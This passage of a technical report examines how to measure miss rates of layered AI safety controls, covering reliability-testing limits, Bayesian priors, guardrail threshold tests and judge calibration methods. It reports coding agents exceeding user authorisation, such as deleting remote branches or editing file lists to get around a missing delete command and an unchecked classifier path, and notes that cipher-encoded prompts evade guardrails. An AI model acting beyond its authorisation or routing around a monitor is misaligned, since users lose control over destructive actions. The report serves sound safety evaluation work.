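Testing 3,000 cases is demanding but feasible, but much lower miss rates are impossible to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If a system just met this requirement, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Repairing faults as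 they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. Using data on six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed.

They give an example to support their argument that tests cannot establish independence at such low rates. Two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. AI controls have the same problem at a smaller scale. In the earlier example, two layers each miss 1% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses. A test of 500 harmful cases would have a 58% chance of finding no joint miss.

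Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Under their assumptions, if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, if the company's stack stopped 3,000 harmful cases in a row, the chance that it would stop all of the next 3,000 would be about one half. At 2,000 harmful outputs a month, those would arrive in a month and a half.

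The slide's 0.1% is far from the rates these authors had in mind, so their argument doesn't rule out testing it. But it does rule out testing the ten-million-fold reduction that comes from assuming seven independent safeguards, each with a 10% miss rate. Supporting that claim would take about 30 million harmful cases without a joint miss, and the company would need 1,250 years to produce that many harmful outputs.

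In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier paper and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have made very long tests easier to run. But they write that as tests grow, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", which decides if each answer was right, can be trusted. For AI controls, the oracle is usually a set of human labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, labelling errors are as common as the misses that the 3,000-case test is supposed to rule out.

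### What prior evidence can add

An analyst often knows something about a control before testing it, such as how similar controls have performed. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates, which the analyst updates with the test results. A good prior can reduce the number of test cases needed, but Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that the prior may have to supply most of the confidence in the conclusion. In one of their examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer can then give it an even chance of surviving a million hours only if they put that chance at about 46% or more before the test.

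A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, doesn't avoid the problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free cases would support certain claims about future operation. With a flat prior, 4,602 were enough. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst about how probability was spread within each range. The number needed rose to between 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and the ranges. Most of the apparent support for the claims had come from details of the flat prior that an assessor would struggle to justify.

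This second calculation is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and wants to show that it is below a less strict limit p. After n cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the limit is at least

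θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the worst case because it assumes that a good system only just meets the target and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, which makes them as hard to tell apart as possible.

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence in the slide's 0.1%, and its engineering target for the joint miss rate is 0.01%. If it is already 90% confident that it has met the target, it needs about 830 harmful cases without a joint miss instead of 3,000. If it is 50% confident, it needs about 3,270, and if it is only 10% confident, about 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the standard method, 69 million with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

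A company needs evidence for the strong prior. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. To justify 90%, the company would therefore need eight earlier stacks, all similar to this one and all shown to have met the 0.01% target. Without such a record, the 90% would be another illustrative rate. However many cases the stack passes, this prior can never support a joint miss rate below 0.01%, because the company has stated no belief about lower rates.

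The method is also strict when a test finds a failure. If the company adds the belief that no stack of this kind could have a joint miss rate below 0.001%, a single joint miss raises the requirement from 830 cases to about 5,400, more than the 4,740 that the standard method needs. In the worst case, a stack that met the target would almost never miss, so one miss is strong evidence that the stack doesn't meet it.

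Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If an assessor sets a minimum only for the two failure rates combined, one failure of a known type reduces confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. Setting a minimum for each type avoids this. They also found that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A company that logs only its judge's total errors, without separating misses from false alarms, has such records.

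*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use all the available information. The objection is fair when a company is weighing the cost of another control against the harm it would prevent, because a worst-case figure would exaggerate the benefit. But the analyst in the running example has no test results and has reported no experience with similar controls, so they would have little to base an informative prior on.

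## Testing guardrails on labelled examples

The analyst could replace the guardrail's assumed 10% with a measured rate by running the guardrail on cases that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and counting its mistakes. This is easier than testing human reviewers, who can get tired over thousands of cases or notice that they are being tested.

### From cases to a miss rate

The tester first collects harmful cases, which give the miss rate, and harmless ones, which give the false-alarm rate. Random sampling of live traffic finds few harmful cases, so testers usually take them from incidents or public benchmarks, or write new ones. The mix of cases in the test then differs from the mix in use. The harmless cases should include some that look suspicious. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, to find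 detectors that react to the words alone.

Next, someone labels each case according to a written policy. If a harmful case is wrongly labelled "harmless", a guardrail that stops it is marked as raising a false alarm. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists policy violations that public benchmarks label as safe. The paper's own tool picked out these cases, so the list doesn't show how common such errors are.

Many guardrails give each case a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. The tester should set the threshold using separate cases, because a threshold chosen on the test cases will work better on them than on new cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* follows this practice, setting one of its two thresholds using only a separate set of legitimate replies and a rule fixed before data collection.

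Finally, the tester runs the guardrail and counts misses and false alarms. Some guardrails occasionally return no verdict, and the tester must decide how to count these cases. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found two guardrails that sometimes wrote the harmful content a prompt asked for instead of classifying the prompt. Young reports that one of them, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts and classified only 49.9% correctly. The other 37.6% probably received responses with no readable verdict. Whether these are misses depends on what the surrounding software does when a verdict is missing.

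### Moving the threshold

Suppose the company tests its guardrail on 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs at three thresholds. The last two columns apply the measured rates to a month of traffic.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Harmful outputs passing per month | Harmless outputs blocked per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 800 | about 2,000 |
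| 0.5 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 200 | about 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 40 | about 160,000 |

Every row shows the same guardrail at a different threshold. With the slide's other two miss rates and its assumption of independence, the risk-reduction factor is 250 at the highest threshold and 5,000 at the lowest. If the analyst quotes the 2% miss rate but engineers later raise the threshold to 0.9 because customers complain about blocked answers, residual risk will be 20 times what the slide shows.

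Real guardrails can be just as sensitive to the threshold. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports the share of harmful cases that several guardrails catch when the threshold allows 1% or 5% false alarms. At 1%, Aegis-Guard-D missed 47% to 82% of harmful cases, depending on the category of prompt or response. At 5%, it missed 22% to 46%.

A better guardrail can improve one rate without worsening the other by much. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells its own AI protection products. It finished the tests by March 2025, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

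| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 stopped only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it blocked over 20 times as many harmless prompts. Mathematics questions accounted for 95 of its 131 false alarms. The false-alarm rate therefore also depends on the mix of test cases, and a company whose customers never ask about mathematics would probably see a much lower rate.

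### One control with several miss rates

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Several published tests of this classifier give very different miss rates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the action, a slower stage reasons about it and can clear it. Anthropic reports results for the filter alone and for both stages together.

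| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the slower stage has the same effect as raising a threshold. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Although the stages run in sequence, multiplying their miss rates doesn't give the combined miss rate, because the slower stage checks only what the filter flags and so can't catch anything the filter missed.

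An action is overeager when the agent is trying to do the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a remote server. Anthropic took the 52 test cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, but it doesn't say who labelled them.

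This set contains only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic says users accept 93% of permission prompts, so employees may have approved other overeager actions without realising it. If those also looked routine to the classifier, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast filter and compare designs, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. With only 52 cases, chance alone leaves a range of 8% to 30% for the miss rate, as calculated earlier.

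The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 tool calls, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked that they were all harmless, or whether they include calls that skip the classifier. If some calls did skip it, the false-alarm rate among the actions that the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test built around such unclear authorisation. It uses 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how vague they are, how many targets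 they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of these, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 20%.

For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, and an action was unsafe if it affected any other target. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled each action by this standard. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. At that rate, the human would disagree with about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be about 76%, so labelling errors probably don't explain the high figure.

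Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the change. Both figures combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had held back, so they partly reflect cases Anthropic had worked on. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Its study with paid testers, covered later, gave a miss rate of 11% on another set of dangerous commands.

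The published miss rates for auto mode therefore range from 5.7% to 81%. If the analyst used these rates for the guardrail and left the rest of the slide unchanged, the risk-reduction factor could range from about 120 to 1,750.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from the mix of cases. Within Ji and colleagues' test alone, auto mode missed 53% of unsafe actions when the task was to cancel jobs and 93% when it was to delete stored files. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 84 came from the file-deletion task. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

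If a company's harmful actions were 90% like Anthropic's synthetic data leaks and 10% like Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, it could expect a miss rate of about 13%. With an even split, it could expect about 43%. Ji and colleagues say their result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and they attribute the difference to the workload rather than a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

The tests also define harm differently. Anthropic counts an action as overeager if it drew an objection or a flag, while Ji and colleagues count an action as unsafe if it affects an unauthorised target, whether or not anyone would have objected. The second definition is easier to apply consistently, but it may include actions that a real user would have tolerated.

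Another choice is whether to count harmful requests or harmful outputs. In Unit 42's test, Platform 1's input filter missed 51 or 58 of the 123 jailbreaks (the report is inconsistent). The underlying model refused most of these prompts or gave a harmless answer, and only five led to harmful outputs. The miss rate is over 40% if the analyst counts requests, but only about 4% of the jailbreaks produced harmful outputs. The running example counts harmful outputs, so the analyst couldn't simply use a rate measured on requests.

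### Coverage and detection

A guardrail can miss a harmful case because it judges the case wrongly or because the case never reaches it. Coverage is the share of harmful cases that reach the layer, and detection is the share of those that the layer catches. Together they give the miss rate:

miss rate = 1 − (coverage × detection)

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review these edits through version control. In Ji and colleagues' test, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were edits of this kind, so coverage was 91 out of 142, or 64%. The classifier caught 27 of the 91 actions it checked, so detection was 30% and the classifier's own miss rate was 70%. Multiplying coverage by detection gives the 19% of unsafe actions that auto mode stopped.

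A perfect classifier would still have missed 36% of the unsafe actions, because those actions were never sent to it. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 81% to about 70%, assuming it caught unsafe edits at the same rate as other unsafe actions.

Coverage depends on the system around the guardrail. In the test, the agent sometimes couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, so it edited the list of files directly. These edits made up 49 of the 51 unsafe edits. The project folders contained files that controlled running systems, and Anthropic's argument about version control is weaker there than in a folder that holds only source code. A company with ordinary source code in its folders might have much better coverage. The exemption remained in a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used in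 its experiments.

A test that feeds cases straight into a classifier measures only detection. To measure coverage, the tester has to run the whole system and log which actions reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues did this and found that none of the 93 file edits, safe or unsafe, reached the classifier.

### Familiar and unseen prompts

A guardrail may score well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same prompts or very similar ones. Young tested ten publicly available guardrails on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or academic research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

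Accuracy counts correct verdicts on harmful and harmless prompts together, so it depends on the mix of prompts. Well over a third of the public prompts are harmless, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones should be blocked. This difference alone lowers the accuracy of any guardrail that lets most prompts through. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but its figures imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

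Qwen3Guard-8B, however, did perform worse on the new prompts. Based on the published figures, it missed about 9% of the harmful public prompts and about 70% of the harmful new ones. These percentages are approximate because the paper's dataset totals don't quite add up. Young suggests that the guardrail may have seen the public prompts in training but acknowledges that the new ones may simply be harder.

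Some of the new labels are also debatable. One prompt asks how ransomware encrypts files for a cybersecurity thesis, and a company might reasonably want its chatbot to answer. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but another company's policy could still differ from theirs.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a larger and more systematic design, although it tests classifiers trained for the study, not finished products. It left out one of its 18 datasets at a time, trained on the other 17 and tested on the one left out. The usual method is to pool several datasets, train on some of the prompts and test on the rest. Across four language models, the usual method gave an AUC between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points higher than testing on a left-out dataset. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

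The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If all the prompts in one dataset are attacks, a classifier can do well on it by recognising its style, but this doesn't help it detect attacks from elsewhere.

AUC describes performance across all thresholds, so the study's figures can't be converted into a miss rate for a guardrail in use. The Gate AI evaluation described in *Confidently Wrong* comes closer to what a company needs because it fixes one threshold with a low false-alarm rate and checks whether that threshold still works on a dataset left out of training.

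Disguising a familiar request can also make it hard to detect. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails against several kinds of attack and found that encoding the prompt, for instance with a letter-substitution cipher, reduced their performance most. A benchmark without encoded prompts would not reveal this weakness.

### Using a measured rate

A measured miss rate also applies only to the version of the guardrail that was tested. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared specialised detectors with general-purpose language models used as guardrails. Within a model family, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught hardly any more harmful cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had about half the false-alarm rate of version 4.5. A company that upgrades its guardrail therefore can't assume that the miss rate has fallen, even if customers see fewer wrongly blocked answers. It also can't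 rely on a general ranking, because different guardrails performed best on harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

If the company in the running example tests its guardrail at a threshold of 0.5 and the guardrail misses 5 of 50 cases, the company can report a 10% miss rate on those cases for that version and threshold. To apply this rate to live traffic, it needs evidence that the test cases resemble the harmful outputs its system produces and that those outputs reach the guardrail. If it knows that the live mix of cases differs from the test mix but not by how much, it can report a separate miss rate for each kind of case and weight these rates once it has estimated the live mix. It has to rerun the test after changing the guardrail or its threshold.

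## Measuring automated judges with calibration sets

A company can measure its judge's miss rate in the same way as a guardrail's, by running the judge on a calibration set of cases that people have already labelled. Many companies run a judge over live traffic to count harmful outputs, and the error rates measured on the calibration set can correct that count. In the running example, one set of labels could therefore replace both the assumed 20% miss rate for the judge and the assumed 2,000 harmful outputs a month.

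### Why the flagged share differs from the harmful share

Suppose the company runs its judge on all 2,000,000 outputs before the guardrail acts. The judge flags 80% of the 2,000 harmful outputs, or 1,600. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 19,980 harmless ones. That makes 21,580 flags, or 1.08% of all outputs, although only 0.1% are harmful.

Misses lower the share of outputs that the judge flags, and false alarms raise it. With these error rates, the two cancel out only if 4.8% of outputs are harmful. The flagged share is too high when fewer outputs than that are harmful and too low when more are.

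A judge's overall agreement with human labels doesn't show how far off its estimated rate will be. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) checked how often AI recommenders suggest items that don't exist in a catalogue. On 201 human-labelled items, an automated judge made 24 errors, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so they partly cancelled and its overall rate was only four percentage points off. A common text-matching rule scored almost as well on a standard accuracy measure (0.86 against 0.90), but on Amazon toys it overstated the share of items that exist by 28 points.

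### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged rate is the sum of the harmful outputs that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

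The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags minus the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is zero, the judge flags both kinds equally often and the formula is undefined.

Now suppose the judge flags 3% of outputs and its sensitivity is 0.80. The corrected rate depends heavily on its specificity.

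| Specificity (invented figures) | Corrected rate | Harmful outputs per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5% | about 51,000 |
| 0.98 | 1.3% | about 26,000 |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0 |

A one-percentage-point difference in the judge's specificity changes the company's estimate from 26,000 harmful outputs a month to none. Sensitivity has a much smaller effect. With specificity at 0.98, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the corrected rate only from 1.5% to 1.1%.

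This imbalance grows as harm becomes rarer. If 1.3% of outputs are harmful, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the result about 77 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, it shifts the result 999 times as much. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a related method and concludes that an accurate false-alarm rate is especially important because modern language models rarely fail.

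In the first example, where the judge flags 1.08% of outputs and its true specificity is 99%, the correction recovers the true rate of 0.1%. If the calibration set gave a specificity of 99.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If it gave 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative.

### Intervals and the allocation of labels

The company knows sensitivity and specificity only from its calibration set, so the corrected rate needs an interval that includes their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the same formula works for harmful and harmless outputs:

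standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n unlabelled outputs and t is the corrected rate. The specificity c comes from m₀ harmless calibration cases, and the sensitivity s from m₁ harmful ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Lee and colleagues first add one right and one wrong verdict to each group of calibration cases, so that a judge that makes no errors on a small set doesn't appear perfect. They also make a similar adjustment to the flagged rate, shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut it off at 0% and 100%.

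If the judge catches 80 of 100 harmful cases, passes 98 of 100 harmless ones and flags 3% of live traffic, the interval for the true share of harmful traffic runs from 0 to 4.1%. Running the judge on more live traffic would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 cases labelled harmless.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels. For the shortest interval, the number of harmless cases per harmful case should be about

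(1/f − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

In the example, the ratio of harmless to harmful cases comes to about ten. With 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful cases, the interval runs from 0.03% to 2.3%. Splitting the same 1,100 labels evenly gives an interval from 0 to 2.6%. The company doesn't know the judge's error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of perhaps ten cases of each kind to set the ratio.

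Their rule gives the best estimate of how much harm there is, but it leaves few harmful cases for measuring the judge's miss rate. With 200 labels, it assigns only 18 to harmful cases. If the judge missed four of them, its miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. A company that wants to replace the slide's 20% needs more harmful cases than the rule provides.

In simulations with 200 calibration cases, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it. But they found that people's time may be better spent labelling a random sample without using the judge. This was true for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two AI answers. On an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough for the correction to give the more precise estimate.

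### Two corrections that failed

Ravikumar tested four recommenders on the film catalogue MovieLens, and the judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of each one's suggestions as non-existent. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to a specificity estimate based on only three labels. Existing films are the positive cases in this study, so specificity is the share of non-existent films that the judge classifies correctly.

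The published figures point to a different cause. They imply that the judge made one error on 43 labelled films, rejecting one of the 40 that existed. That error gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the four uncorrected rates. If the judge had accepted that film, the correction would have left all four rates unchanged. Separately, the judge recognised all the non-existent films, but there were only three, so this result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%.

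The correction worked better on Amazon toys, where about half of the suggested items didn't exist. The rates ranged from 49% to 61% before correction and from 44% to 65% after it, and none came close to zero.

In the other case, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the numerator of the correction is specificity minus one, which cannot be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that reports no failures gives no information about the number of defects, and that only independent human review can supply it.

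In one system, nobody had connected the automated judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate failed none of those 125. A calibration set for the judge alone would have measured the accuracy of verdicts that had no effect on which conversations passed.

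Connecting the judge to the gate might have created a different problem, false alarms. Two people separately labelled 80 conversations and found defects in 19% and 11% of them, whereas the judge had noted a suspected bug in 57% of the 220. If the two sets are comparable, most of the judge's notes were wrong.

The 23 defects rest on only one analyst's review, and the test conversations included more difficult situations than ordinary customers would create. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if the gate flags 10% of conversations, true prevalence could be 29% to 56%. They present this only as a rough illustration, because they assumed the specificity and took the sensitivity from counts of recurring problems, not individual conversations.

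### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's count without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of traffic, and the judge's average error on that sample is subtracted from its rate on all traffic:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of all outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 34 and people find 14 harmful. The corrected rate is 3% − (3.4% − 1.4%), or 1.0%.

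A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

The judge flagged a larger share of this sample than of the traffic as a whole, so the sample probably had a slightly higher rate of harmful outputs too. To correct for this, the analyst lowers the human rate by an amount that depends on the weight λ (lambda), choosing the λ that makes the estimate least variable. If λ is one third, the estimate is 1.3%. A λ of one gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of zero leaves the human rate unchanged.

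*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on human votes between pairs of AI answers, using labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In simulations with only 20 labelled cases, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also considerably biased.

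Chen and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, far above the 0.1% in the running example. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues still give a rough estimate of how many labels the company would need. The table assumes that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and that the company wants to know its base rate to within 0.05 percentage points, a range of 1,000 to 3,000 harmful outputs a month.

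| Method (invented example) | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | about 15,400 |
| PPI++ | about 14,500 |
| PPI | over 150,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | over 240,000 |

Even the best use of the judge saves only about 6% of the labels, because just 7% of the outputs it flags are harmful. With PPI or Rogan–Gladen, the company would be better off without the judge. The company could save more labels by checking flagged outputs separately and randomly auditing the traffic the judge passes, as a later section explains.

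Shen and colleagues propose estimating the rate of harmful outputs and both of the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to ranges consistent with the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. On a dataset of unsafe AI outputs, it reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to over 30% when labels were scarce. But if an analyst fixes the error rates at wrong values, collecting more data won't remove the resulting bias.

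The methods also need different samples: PPI and PPI++, as described here, need a random sample of the same traffic. Rogan–Gladen works even if half of the calibration cases are harmful and only 0.1% of live outputs are, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration and test sets with different true rates, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

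### Building the calibration set

As in guardrail tests, most of the harmful cases have to come from sources other than random sampling. To replace the 20% on the slide, the company needs the judge's conditional miss rate, which is the share of harmful outputs the judge misses among those the guardrail let through, so it should test the judge on those outputs.

A calibration set must not take its harmful cases only from the judge's own flags, because the judge would then appear to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded an early set of labels for a similar reason. The annotator had decided whether each item existed by looking at possible matches chosen by the text-matching program under test. The annotator never saw the matches that the program had overlooked, so the program seemed to find every existing item on the catalogue where it actually made the most errors.

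The number of harmless cases matters just as much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. Its calibration set had 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones. The judge wrongly accepted three of the dissimilar pairs, so its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. This may be good enough when similar pairs are common, but it would be useless for a harm that affects one output in 1,000.

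Cases from the same conversation or document aren't independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. A company could resample whole conversations in the same way.

Labelling should also be blind, but Ravikumar's original form showed the judge's verdict. A second round that hid the verdict reproduced 95% of 59 labels, but it also changed some of the possible matches on the form, so Ravikumar doesn't claim that the verdict had no influence.

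At least two people should label each case independently, and the company should report how often they disagreed before they settled their differences. The two annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations, but most of that agreement was on conversations that both considered fine. One annotator found 15 defects and the other found nine, with only eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.83.

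### Reusing a calibration after a change

If the company replaces its judge, it can test the new one on the existing labelled cases without more human labelling, as long as nobody used those cases to develop the new judge. The cases are harder to reuse if the company replaces the AI system whose outputs the judge assesses, because the judge may make different errors on the new system's outputs.

Suppose a new system has the same base rate of 0.1%, but its style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the company corrects the count with the old calibration, its estimate rises from 2,000 harmful outputs a month to about 14,600. If the new style lowered the false-alarm rate instead, a more harmful system could appear safer.

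Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from a benchmark, and one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When both models shared one calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction made the more accurate model appear 33 points worse (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.09 on that model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

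Calibrating each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. PPI++ put the better model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A low J or a large difference is a warning sign, but a shared calibration can be unsafe even without either. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put one of them 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

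A company that changes its AI system therefore needs some new human labels to check whether the old calibration still holds. Fiedler notes that this check uses up part of the labelling effort that reusing the calibration was supposed to save.

### Errors that calibration cannot correct

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the judge misses the same harms as the labellers, the calibration set understates its miss rate. Suppose labellers recognise 80 of 100 harmful outputs and mark the other 20 harmless. The judge catches 76 of the 80 but only 2 of the 20. Its measured miss rate is 5% (4 of 80), while its true miss rate is 22% (22 of 100). More labels from the same people would make the company more confident in the 5% figure without correcting it.

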